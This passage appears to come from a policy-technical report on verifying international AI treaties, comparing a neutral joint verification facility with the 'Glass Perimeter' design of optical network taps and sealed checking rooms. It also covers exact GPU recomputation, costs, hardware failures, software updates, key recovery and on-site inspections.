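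Cankaya's summary of the record is less accurate. It suggests that the simple devices succeeded, but Kütt and Glaser write that no system, simple or complex, has satisfied host and inspector at the same time. The 6502 and analogue prototypes have a better chance, but neither has been tested on a real warhead with a suspicious state involved. The complex systems did work as measuring instruments, but nobody could show a rival that they did nothing besides measure.

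The lack of an accepted device also has a political cause. No treaty between the United States and Russia has required inspectors to confirm that warheads are genuine, so neither state has had to decide how much doubt it would accept. The two sides did agree on neutron counters for New START, using equipment that included commercial parts. Those counters measured something much less sensitive than warhead confirmation would, which suggests that agreement depends on how secret the data is as well as how simple the device is.

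Still, the record is a good reason not to base an AI treaty on a modern processor that both sides are supposed to trust. Cankaya proposes a system in which each side relies on its own processors and the two sides inspect only simple parts together.

### From warheads to AI models

An AI check needs far more computation than a warhead check. Running a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, takes about a trillion multiplications for each word or part of a word. The 6502 processor has no multiply instruction, and even if it could do a million multiplications a second, it would need nearly 12 days for one word. It can directly address only 65,536 bytes of memory, while the model's weights take up about a trillion bytes.

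The test also has to be programmable. Two states can agree on a plutonium threshold and use it for decades, but the verifier will want to ask new questions and use new methods as AI models change. Nuclear researchers want flexibility too. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues) describes a barrier that could serve several kinds of measurement, and *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes one intended to avoid the custom hardware and limited processing of earlier barriers. But the conventional view, as described in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (Brotz and Hymel, 2016), is that authentication gets harder as equipment becomes more complex. Any new program could also contain a hidden switch,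 so the two sides would have to review each one.

In other respects, the AI check is easier. A prover can commit to its weights today, and the two sides can test an exact copy months later, perhaps on a machine they hadn't finished building when training ended. Inspectors cannot do this with a warhead that its owner has taken apart. Testing later is less useful if the treaty is meant to prevent the use of a dangerous model in the meantime.

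The two sides can also repeat the test on an American machine and a Chinese one and investigate any difference in the results. A computation can give the same answer each time if the programmers control how the machines round numbers, whereas radiation measurements vary by chance. All the machines would have to stay inside the same protected building, because each extra one could also leak the weights.

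That building doesn't have to belong to the prover. A state is unlikely to send a warhead to a site it shares with a rival, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one disk, which the prover can encrypt before sending. The prover would still own the model, but it wouldn't have to build the machine or control the surroundings, the other two advantages of Glaser's cheating host.

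## Two designs for a checking system that rivals could accept

Since the prover can copy its model and send the copy elsewhere, the checking machine doesn't have to be in the prover's building. In their main proposal, Harack and colleagues would therefore move the secret data to a neutral site that both sides have inspected. Cankaya would keep the data in the prover's building and let each side check it there with its own computers. Both designs are mostly theoretical.

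### The jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues' design needs two buildings. One is the data centre where the prover trains its model. The other is a checking facility, preferably in a neutral country, where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. A third state or an international body would run it. In the opening case, the check would go like this:

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in the prover's data centre and install sensors that would reveal tampering.
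2. While the model trains, this hardware produces a stream of commitments to the code, the training data and the weights. The verifier receives the commitments, and the data stay with the prover.
3. When the two sides are ready, the prover sends the data to the neutral facility in encrypted form. The verifier sends its test questions.
4. The facility decrypts the data inside a TEE, recomputes the commitments and compares them with the ones the verifier received during training. If they match, these are the data the prover really used.
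5. The agreed programs count the run's arithmetic operations and put the verifier's questions to the finished model.
6. Both sides learn whether the run met each of the two conditions, and the facility deletes the data.

Step 5 includes the private test described under confidential computing. The other steps tie that test to a particular training run. The programs can check detailed rules because they work directly on the data rather than on an indirect sign such as electricity use.

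The verifier wants a short delay between training and checking. The prover often wants a long one, because its secrets lose value with age.

Harack and colleagues describe a lock that would make the delay less dangerous to the verifier. The prover's hardware encrypts the finished weights with two keys, one from each side, so neither side can decrypt them alone. Once the model has passed its tests, the verifier hands over its key and the prover can start using the model. The verifier never gets the prover's key. However, the lock lets the verifier hold back a model that may have cost billions of dollars. They see this as useful pressure on the prover to clear up any doubts. If the agreement collapsed before the verifier handed over its key, the prover would have to train the model again.

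#### Where the commitments come from

The AI chips can produce the commitments themselves. Chips with confidential computing can already attest which program they are running, and that program can commit to its inputs and outputs. This is the quicker route, but it excludes older chips and relies on the manufacturer's keys.

Network equipment can do the same job from outside the chips. A device on the cables generates commitments to all the traffic that passes through it. The prover keeps a full copy of the traffic, and the verifier gets only the commitments. This approach also works for older chips.

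Chips working on the same task exchange so much data that recording all of it would be impractical. Harack and colleagues would instead place the devices around pods, groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work as a unit. Another device at the edge of the building would record traffic again as it leaves, so someone falsifying a record would have to do so in both places to escape detection.

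When traffic is encrypted, the neutral facility can connect a commitment to readable data only if it has the key. Harack and colleagues suggest that the chips may need a fresh key for each job. If the chips used their permanent secret keys, the prover would have to reveal the keys that protect its other work.

The record is complete only if nothing can bypass it. The strictest solution is an air gap, where the building has no connection to the outside and separate couriers bring encrypted disks and their keys. But an air gap stops the monitoring equipment from reporting to anyone outside, and Harack and colleagues leave open how the two sides would know that nobody had interfered with it. A wired building avoids this problem, but both sides have to control exactly which signals may leave.

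#### The ideal and its limits

The goal of this design is verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can tell what the prover did, but the prover can later prove it "exactly and completely", at a time and place of its choosing. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that achieves this, and offer the two buildings as an approximation.

They state three limits on what it could verify:

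- A program must be able to check the rule by examining digital data. A limit on arithmetic operations meets this condition. A ban on using a model to plan an invasion would meet it only if the records showed the purpose of each use.
- The design alone cannot verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. An AI system that browses the web can bring in data and send data out, and Harack and colleagues warn that this may raise problems nobody can resolve. The limit matters more now that AI agents do so much of their work online.
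- Software must be able to make the judgement, unless the two sides accept the risks of bringing in human assessors when automated tests give an unclear answer.

The neutral facility is also a very attractive target, because it would hold both sides' secrets. Harack and colleagues write that builders could start at once, but the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They call the success or failure of such facilities a major crux for AI verification. A facility that only runs checks could at least be small and fully air-gapped, which no commercial data centre could practically be.

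The facility's location affects who could interfere with it. A host state can always seize a building on its territory, so each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the memory if the facility came under attack. Harack and colleagues suggest building several facilities in different countries, so that no single host could block every check and the two sides could repeat a disputed check elsewhere.

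### The Glass Perimeter

Harack and colleagues propose a network device that has to satisfy both sides, but they aren't sure a fast enough one can. They ask whether two independently designed devices could produce the same commitments and check each other, even if neither device is trusted by both sides. Cankaya builds his whole design on this idea. He recommends that researchers largely give up on making advanced processors that two rivals both trust. Each side would use processors that it alone trusts, and both would jointly inspect only the parts that connect and enclose the processors.

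These parts contain no digital logic. The most important is the optical splitter, which copies a light signal into two fibres. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The system also needs one-way links, which have only a laser at one end and only a receiver at the other. Walls and filters around the machines keep signals from leaving by other routes. A simplified account of the design, also from 2026, calls it the Glass Perimeter because the boundary between the two sides' electronics is made of glass.

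#### Recording what the data centre does

The verifier places network taps on the cables that connect each group of the prover's chips to the outside. Each tap copies all passing traffic, hashes it in slices and sends out only the hashes. The tap is a fixed circuit that runs no software, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

The verifier owns the tap, but the tap has access to the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to be sure that it sends out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares those hashes with the tap's output. They won't match if the tap sends anything else.

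The light could still carry extra information, for instance in the exact timing of the pulses. The prover therefore puts a relay on the line, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light with its own timing. Because the relay could change the hashes, another splitter sends a copy of the relayed signal back to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent. Each side can thus observe the other's equipment at work without having to open its chips.

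The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list that explains it. In one entry, the prover might state that a certain series of hashes belongs to a reply to a user. Nobody has to trust the list, because a later check will compare it with the data.

#### Checking a sample

The check takes place in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The room has at least three computer systems, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each comes from a different supply chain.

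1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used.
3. Splitters give every system the same data. Each checks that the data match the hashes, then repeats the computation.
4. If the result matches the recorded one, each system runs the agreed programs that look for violations.
5. The systems compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree, and both sides see it.

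If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, the prover may have declared false settings or run something else, or there may be a technical fault. If the three systems disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

The verifier can pick hashes from last year's records as well as today's. It can also use software that didn't exist when the prover ran the computation, so a prover who cheated would have to pass future tests as well as present ones.

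#### How a small device can supervise a fast one

The verifier may not have a fast AI processor that it trusts, but only a small, simple device whose logic it can prove correct. Cankaya proposes letting a fast, untrusted machine repeat the computation without receiving the answer the prover claimed.

Suppose the prover claims that 17 × 23 is 392. The small device sends the fast machine the problem, 17 × 23, but not the claimed answer. An honest machine returns 391, and the small device reports a mismatch. A machine secretly working for the prover would have to return 392 to hide the false claim, but it never received that number. In a real check, the answer is a long list of numbers from inside the model, so a lucky guess is practically impossible.

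A corrupt machine could still return nonsense and cause a false alarm, but it would have great difficulty making a false claim pass unless it had another way to learn what the prover claimed. Withholding the answer works less well for a one-word verdict, which is easy to guess, so there the two sides have to rely on comparing machines from different makers. Withholding the answer also doesn't protect the prover's secrets, because the fast machine needs the weights to do its work, so the sealed room has to protect them.

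*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby et al., 2016) had already divided the work between a fast chip and a trusted one. An ASIC is a chip made for one specific task. The paper considers a buyer who trusts only a factory with old, slow technology. A fast chip from an untrusted factory produces a mathematical proof with every answer, and a slow chip from the trusted factory checks the proof. For some kinds of calculation, the pair did at least as well as a trusted chip doing all the work itself. This method catches a wrong answer even if the fast chip already holds the false answer that the cheat wants it to give. Cankaya's method doesn't offer that protection, but it avoids producing proofs, which still takes a very large amount of computation for large AI models.

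Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research system in which a small "sentry" stands between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases a result only if it is correct. Its design is 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers short enough for formal verification.

### Why the recomputation must match exactly

Both designs may have to repeat part of the prover's work. Requiring the repeated answer to match the original exactly makes the result a clear pass or fail. If a rough match were enough, the two sides would have to decide how much difference to accept, and a prover could hide data in the small differences or use them to disguise a change to its software. Three different computers would also keep producing different answers even when nobody had cheated.

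Exact matches are hard to get because computers round their results. Suppose a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many small circuits, so the order of addition depends on the chip and the software. Many engineers therefore treat the small differences between runs as unavoidable noise.

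In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran a range of language models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary, unmodified software to find out where the differences come from. He changed one condition at a time and compared the models' outputs and, in some tests, their internal values.

| What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Another GPU of the same model, in a different company's cloud | None |
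| A minor firmware difference | None |
| Spreading the model's layers over one, two or four GPUs | None |
| The content of other requests that the GPU handled at the same time | None |
| The number of those requests (the batch size) | Usually a small change, but none when the model read prompts above about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| A different model of GPU | A small change |
| A major update of the mathematical software | Internal values changed by 1–5% |

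When all the conditions stayed the same, the results were identical to the last bit, except for one compressed model. Some programs for compressed models let several parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. This model gave different results each time with such a program, and identical ones after Cankaya switched to a different program. He found no other source of true randomness, and reports that programs of this kind have become rare in modern software.

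The prover can therefore make its results repeatable by declaring its hardware, software, weights and how it divides the model among GPUs, and by avoiding those programs. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. A match also supports the declaration, because false settings often produce different rounding.

The checking computers don't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several NVIDIA GPUs round their sums. The A100, for example, adds eight products at a time and drops any digits outside a 26-bit window. For some functions, such as exponentials, the program looks up the GPU's exact answer in a 4-gigabyte table that covers every possible 32-bit input. The program predicted every bit of the internal values for the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. Most tests covered separate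 parts of a model with four billion parameters, but Cankaya also reproduced a full pass through all 36 layers.

This result matters for rivals because China could check a computation from an American GPU on Chinese processors. However, the program is a proof of concept and Cankaya has not optimised its speed, so it is unclear how many checks a real system could run. His experiments also cover running models but not training them.

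Other groups make the results repeatable by changing how the model runs. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size in 2025, which reduced the GPU's output by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims that its V4 model does this with minimal loss. He also mentions Verde, a 2025 system that got identical results from several kinds of NVIDIA GPU by doing the sums in a fixed order and using more precise numbers.

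Whole numbers avoid the problem, because adding them in a different order doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that produced the same hash on the two main families of processors, ARM and x86-64, and whether it used one processor thread or sixteen. But a prover would have to run its models in this form from the start, whereas Cankaya's method works with the software that companies already use.

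### Two checks with a shared flaw

Both designs depend on several checks that back each other up. Harack and colleagues would like to run confidential computing and network recording in parallel, and Cankaya compares computers from three sources. In the earlier example, a cheat with a 20% chance of passing one check and a 5% chance of passing another had only a 1% chance of passing both (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01), provided the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Now suppose there is a 3% chance that both checks share a flaw that lets the cheat past them, perhaps because they use the same software library. The cheat's overall chances of passing each check are still 20% and 5%. But the chance of passing both is now the 3% from the shared flaw plus about 0.35% from separate flaws, or roughly 3.4%, which is more than three times the original 1%.

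Adding more checks with the same flaw would not bring the figure below 3%. Cankaya therefore wants the computers in the sealed room to share as little hardware, software and architecture as possible. Such different machines would normally round their sums differently and constantly get different results, so his design requires that different chips be able to reproduce each other's results exactly.

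### Comparing the designs

| | Jointly verified data centre | Glass Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chips and software in the neutral facility, the source of the commitments, and the guards and sensors at both sites | Splitters, one-way links, enclosures, and the guards and sensors; each side also needs some processors of its own that it trusts |
| Readiness | A few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues | Weeks or months to install is Cankaya's target, but several parts still need development |
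| Cost | No overall estimate; needs a new secure building as well as equipment at the prover's sites | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1% |
| Confidentiality | Encrypted secrets travel to another country | Secrets stay in the prover's building, and only hashes and verdicts leave |
| Who can block a result | Either side, or the host state | Any of the parties whose computers must agree, or the prover as host |

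For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, Cankaya's cost targets come to less than $300 million and ideally less than $30 million. These are the amounts he thinks governments and companies would accept, not estimates of what the equipment will cost.

The Glass Perimeter has the stronger answer to hidden circuits. Harack and colleagues' neutral facility would run large models on advanced chips, and no one can currently show that such a chip is free of trojans. Guards and an air gap could keep a trojan from sending out the weights, but it could still falsify the verdict. In Cankaya's room, trojans would have to falsify the verdict in the same way on three unrelated systems.

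The neutral facility's advantage is that the prover doesn't control its surroundings. In the Glass Perimeter, the verifier's taps and computers sit in the prover's building for years, and the verifier relies on cameras, seals and visits to know that nobody has altered them.

The Glass Perimeter also suits the opening case less well. A model that answers users' questions sends and receives little data, which a tap can easily record, but during training thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Cankaya writes that the taps would have to either surround the whole cluster, which would make each unit to be checked very large, or record a random sample of the much heavier traffic inside it.

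The two designs can also be combined. Harack and colleagues' neutral facility could use three systems from different sources to do the checking, with splitters between them. Cankaya similarly asks whether a few shared checking rooms would be safer than one in every data centre. Secrets could leak from fewer places, but the prover would have to send its data to the shared rooms.

### Objections

#### Undeclared data centres

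Neither design can find a secret data centre. Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images, intelligence work and the tracking of AI chips to find one, and they point out that a large data centre needs a lot of electricity. They also suggest a private computation in which the prover supplies its power grid records, the verifier supplies its own estimates, and a program compares the two without showing either side the other's data. They warn that a badly designed comparison could still reveal where a country's main power loads are. The second design leaves hidden sites to other measures, which its author has argued will be more political than technical.

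#### Harmless mismatches

A failed comparison doesn't show whether anyone cheated. A stray particle may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. If the sides make 10,000 checks a day and one in 100,000 fails by accident, they will get a false alarm every ten days on average. A cheat could use such faults as an excuse, but Cankaya also worries that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. He cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

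He replies that the two sides should test the system thoroughly before relying on it, so that they know which faults to expect and how often. They should also agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, until they can tell a fault from a violation. He leaves the steps themselves to future work.

An obvious first step after a mismatch is to repeat the check. If the fault was in the checking room, the mismatch will probably disappear. If a chip made a mistake during the original computation, the mismatch will remain, because the prover has committed to the wrong answer. One such case means little, but accidents should be rare, and they should be no more common in computations that the prover has a reason to hide. The verifier may also learn a little more than the agreed verdict from each failed comparison, so Cankaya wants a fixed limit on how many failures the two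 sides tolerate before they investigate.

#### Secret locations

Armed forces may refuse to show inspectors where their computers are, so Harack and colleagues suggest housing their data centres in ordinary shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared site and seal it, and the prover could then take it anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it, through a network that hides the container's location.

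Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative. Even the sensor readings might help an enemy find the container, so only a privacy-preserving program should process them. A broken chip could not be replaced until the container returned to the inspection site, unless the owner had installed spares.

### What engineers have built so far

The trials by OpenMined and its partners did not include a neutral building under joint guard or commitments from the original training run, so the parts specific to Harack and colleagues' design remain untested.

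Many of the Glass Perimeter's parts are ordinary products. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Prototypes exist for TrustGuard's sentry and for Cankaya's program that imitates GPUs. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun to study taps for AI data centres and run initial experiments on proving that a computer's memory is empty, which would help after a check on secret data.

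The more unusual parts are less developed. A tap needs a companion device that strips hidden information out of network messages. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but nobody has made the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Engineers also have to find out whether simple splitters work on the fastest cables inside AI data centres, and how to power the sealed room without creating a path for leaks. Cankaya describes his paper as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

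## Building verifiable stacks and keeping them verified

Harack and colleagues hold that existing technologies make mutual verification possible if somebody builds the stacks, or rebuilds existing ones, in a form that both sides can check, and if both sides then monitor them for as long as the agreement lasts. Several groups have estimated the time and cost of building. Keeping the stacks verified has received less attention, although a stack that both sides trusted may have new chips, new firmware and a leaked key within a year.

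### Estimates of time and cost

#### New features in AI chips

New features inside the AI chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. That makes five and a half to eight years, if the companies cooperate. Harack and colleagues expect both NVIDIA and Huawei might have to take part.

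The extra circuits would add few transistors to a chip. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add less than 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. But Ansari also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms.

#### Separate devices

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install separate verification devices in as little as several months of focused effort, because many of these devices don't need leading-edge chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and removes hidden signals. The paper estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers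 for a few months. This estimate assumes that somebody guards the building so that no traffic can bypass the gateway, and that the data centre answers customers' questions rather than training models.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs can produce about 385,000 tokens a second, and that each token leaves the building in a package of roughly 250 bytes. The unit would therefore send out 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits a second.

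To be safe, Cankaya allowed for a hundred times as much traffic. He arrived at about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in all. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which uses the same type of unit, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01%. Taps inside the data centre would cost more:

| Where the taps are | What they record | Estimated share of the data centre's cost |
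|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Questions, answers and commands | About 0.01% or less |
| Links to storage | The models and datasets that the chips load and save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Random samples of the data that chips exchange as they compute | 0.2–1.5% |

The $885,000 covers only materials, not the engineers, the guards or the computers that later check the records. Many chips also exchange data over copper cables inside a rack, and a simple optical splitter can't copy that data. Cankaya expects that tapping these cables would need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation before production could start.

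#### Facilities and enclosures

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Those five years have to cover the neutral facility and its security as well as the devices. Converting an existing building might save time, but inspectors would have to check every inch of it.

FlexHEG is a proposed guarantee processor and secure enclosure around an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie think manufacturers could scale up a basic version relatively quickly and reach a very high level of assurance later. Their figure of 5–10% of the chip's price was only an illustration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and enclosure separate, which simplifies the design and lets different parties make them.

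#### What has happened since

There is little evidence so far to test these estimates against. Harack and colleagues published theirs in 2025, and in April 2026 Cankaya still wrote that a working prototype would be the most convincing evidence that network taps are feasible. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where engineers discussed what to build demonstrations from. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with but less secure than custom circuits.

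This doesn't refute the estimate of several months, which assumed a focused effort that nobody seems to have funded yet. But most of the estimates come from people proposing the designs, and they leave out the time two rivals would spend arguing over each component. Harack and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States used special equipment to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory. Engineers had started developing that equipment years before the treaty was signed.

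### Replacing broken chips

AI chips fail often. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. About 59% of these, or roughly 4.6 a day, came from problems with the GPUs or their memory. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 28 GPU failures a day.

Another Meta team, working with older A100 chips, found 6.5 hardware failures a day per thousand servers. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs in about 12,500 servers would have about 81 failures a day, counting all types of hardware. Both figures predate the newest chips, which may fail more or less often. Many failures need only a restart, so there would be fewer replacements than failures. But when one GPU fails in NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU racks, technicians often swap a whole tray of four.

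If all 28 GPU failures need a new part and two inspectors spend an hour on each, four pairs of inspectors could handle them in an eight-hour shift. The parties to a treaty could afford that, but the prover would have foreign inspectors among its servers all day.

The prover could instead leave broken servers switched off until a weekly visit. Each would wait three and a half days on average. With eight GPUs in a server, about 780 GPUs would be idle at any time, or 0.8% of the site's GPUs. This is probably a better arrangement for both sides.

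The inspectors also need to see what happens to the old chips. At 28 a day, the prover would remove about 10,000 a year. If it reported healthy chips as broken, it could collect enough of them for a secret data centre. Destroying the removed chips in front of the inspectors would prevent this and protect any secrets left in them.

The design determines how closely inspectors must examine replacement parts. If the chips have to attest their own work, a replacement needs the same scrutiny as the original. If trusted taps surround the chips, inspectors mainly need to know that the replacement has no transmitter or other way to bypass the taps.

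The checking machine is much easier to maintain. At Meta's rate for Llama 3, a machine with eight GPUs would have a GPU failure about once every 450 days. Both sides could attend every repair and take the spare part from a store they had sealed together when they bought the original batch.

### Approving software updates

Any update to the measured software changes its hash, so the appraisers will reject the machine until the two sides add a new reference value. A speaker in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that attestation can show that a device has the latest security updates. But before the two sides add the new value, they have to agree that the update is safe, so they need to repeat the source-code review and the separate builds, and update any formal proof they rely on.

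Security fixes could keep reviewers busy. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024, about one a week, in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. If each fix needed a month of joint review, four or five reviews would be under way at any time. Manufacturers usually combine several fixes in one release, which would reduce the number of reviews. The two sides could also accept only security fixes, since new features bring new flaws.

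Speed is the harder problem, because once a manufacturer releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The prover will want to install the fix within days, but the verifier will want time to check it for trojans. A verifier that hoped to exploit the flaw could also pretend to need more time.

One workable rule would let either side stop the checking machine but require both to act together to change it. If the machine needed a fix, the prover would withhold its weights until the fix was installed, and the verifier would reject results from any software it hadn't approved. A two-week delay would do little harm to most tests, because the prover has already committed to its model.

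A prover with something to hide could use the same rule to stall, so the treaty would need a deadline. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty could also make refusal itself a violation.

Equipment in a working data centre can't wait so easily. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit could earn $100,000 a day, so closing a site with 100,000 GPUs would cost about $39 million a day. This is another reason to build taps as fixed circuits, which have no software to update. Where each side uses its own computers to check results, it can also install fixes without the other's consent. The two sides would then rerun some old checks to confirm that their computers still give matching results.

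Aarne and Petrie discuss a related problem with the rules that FlexHEG devices would enforce. They consider giving each update a limited lifetime so that everyone has to keep up to date, extending that lifetime if the parties disagree, and keeping a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Approvals for a checking machine's software could expire in the same way. For example, the machine would stop loading new secrets a year after the last joint review, until the two sides reviewed it again.

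### Recovering from a leaked key

Manufacturers have a standard way to recover from many firmware flaws. On AMD's server processors, the attestation key depends on both the chip's secret and the firmware version. In simplified form, with three versions and a chip secret s, the chip derives the keys from these values:

- version 3: H(s)
- version 2: H(H(s))
- version 1: H(H(H(s)))

If an attacker uses a flaw in version 1 to steal that version's value, they still can't work out the value for version 2, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. AMD can fix the flaw in version 2 and certify the new key. Appraisers can then reject reports from version 1, and the owner keeps the same chip.

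This doesn't work if the attacker obtains s, or if the flaw is in the chip's circuits or the permanent code it runs first. The inexpensive physical attack of 2025 exploited the way processors encrypt their memory, which a firmware update can't change. Baker and colleagues illustrate what replacing flawed hardware might cost. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to one estimate. The same number of H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and many more AI chips are in use today.

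The two sides also have to decide what to do about old reports. Suppose somebody steals a key in March and nobody notices until September. All reports from those six months are now in doubt, and the thief can sign new ones with earlier dates. If both sides kept a copy of each report when it arrived, they can at least reject any report that turns up later with a date before the theft.

They can then repeat the doubtful checks on a repaired machine. The prover's commitments still identify the right weights and data, unless the stolen key also produced them. Repeating the checks can often correct a false "compliant" result, but it can't undo a leak, so the machine should hold secrets only during a test.

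A checking machine doesn't have to rely on its manufacturer for new keys. Harack and colleagues mention the ceremonies that protect the main signing key of the internet's address system. Trusted people from several countries meet to use that key under close observation. Two states could hold a similar ceremony to create a new key inside the machine and record the key's public half.

The two states should avoid a system that requires every key. Harack and colleagues warn that if a system needs five keys from five places, destroying any one key stops it for good. Each state could instead hold three keys, and the system could require any two from each state. Neither state could then act alone, and the system would survive the loss of one key on each side.

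### Ageing cryptography

A treaty may outlast the cryptography it starts with. A large enough quantum computer could derive the private keys behind RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that most chips use for attestation, though nobody is known to have built one. In 2024, NIST published standards for signatures that should resist such computers, and a draft plan from the same year would end US government use of the older signatures by 2035.

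Signatures are fairly easy to change in software, but harder to change in a chip that has an older type of key in its fuses or permanent code that recognises only the older signatures. Such a chip may need replacing even if it otherwise works. The new signatures are also larger. A common RSA signature takes up 256 bytes, while one of the new standard types takes up 3,309. The extra size makes little difference to a server but can matter in a small security chip. The OpenTitan and Caliptra security chips already support quantum-resistant signatures.

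Old reports need protection too, since someone with a quantum computer could forge a report and backdate it to 2027. Before the old signatures become unsafe, the two sides can hash their whole archive and sign that hash with the new method. A report forged later would not be in that archive.

Commitments should last longer, because they rely on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken much less. Mathematicians may still find a weakness in a particular function. In 2017, more than twenty years after the release of the SHA-1 hash function, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A prover who could do this with the treaty's hash function could prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash. The prover would have to prepare both before committing, so a commitment made before the discovery would probably stay safe. Using two unrelated hash functions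 from the start would add little work and protect against a flaw in either one.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

The two sides also need to know that nobody has altered the hardware between repairs. No single method can show this, and most methods reveal something about the site.

| Method | What it can detect | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Seals on doors, cases and screws | That somebody has opened them since the last visit | Almost nothing |
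| Cameras | People approaching or changing the hardware | Staff, routines, screens and the layout of the machines |
| Sound, movement and radar sensors | Drilling, or a rack that moves | How busy the machines are, and perhaps where they are |
| Power meters | Undeclared equipment or unexpected work | The overall workload, or even data if the readings are very frequent |
| Portal monitoring (checks at every entrance) | Chips, disks or transmitters going in or out | Deliveries and staff movements |
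| Random inspections | Changes that are still visible when inspectors arrive | Whatever the inspectors can see |
| Challenge inspections, which the verifier can demand | A particular suspected violation | A sensitive site, and what the verifier's spies suspect |

A seal can be as simple as clear varnish with glitter in it, brushed over a screw. Inspectors photograph the random pattern and compare it with the screw at their next visit. The seal leaves lasting evidence if someone opens the case, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Suppose inspectors arrive at random, once every 30 days on average, and the prover needs three days to alter a machine and restore it. Without a seal, the chance that an inspector arrives during those three days is about 10%. With a good seal, the next inspector will notice the tampering even if the machine has already been restored.

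Cameras can raise an alarm immediately, but they record more than seals do. Harack and colleagues think most monitoring need not reduce the prover's security, which is plausible for seals but optimistic for some sensors. For example, several timed recordings of one loud noise could help somebody locate a secret military computer. One precaution is to analyse the recordings inside the protected building and send out only an alarm. The cameras and the computers that analyse their pictures then need their own keys, updates and repairs.

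Portal monitoring becomes harder as electronics shrink. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Harack and colleagues also worry about small drones that could carry equipment into a building. Guards would have to search people thoroughly, and the two sides would have to limit the number of entrances and visitors.

Inspectors are a risk to the prover as well. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host's staff accompany inspectors everywhere, as in nuclear arms control. Challenge inspections are the most contentious type because the host doesn't choose the time or place. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand these inspections and lets the host cover sensitive equipment. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but an AI agreement shouldn't rely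 on states demanding them often.

### When monitoring stops

A power cut might disable the cameras for six hours without anyone intending to cheat. If the seals are intact and the portal guards stayed at their posts, the two sides can probably carry on. If every method failed at once, they have to assume somebody may have altered the hardware.

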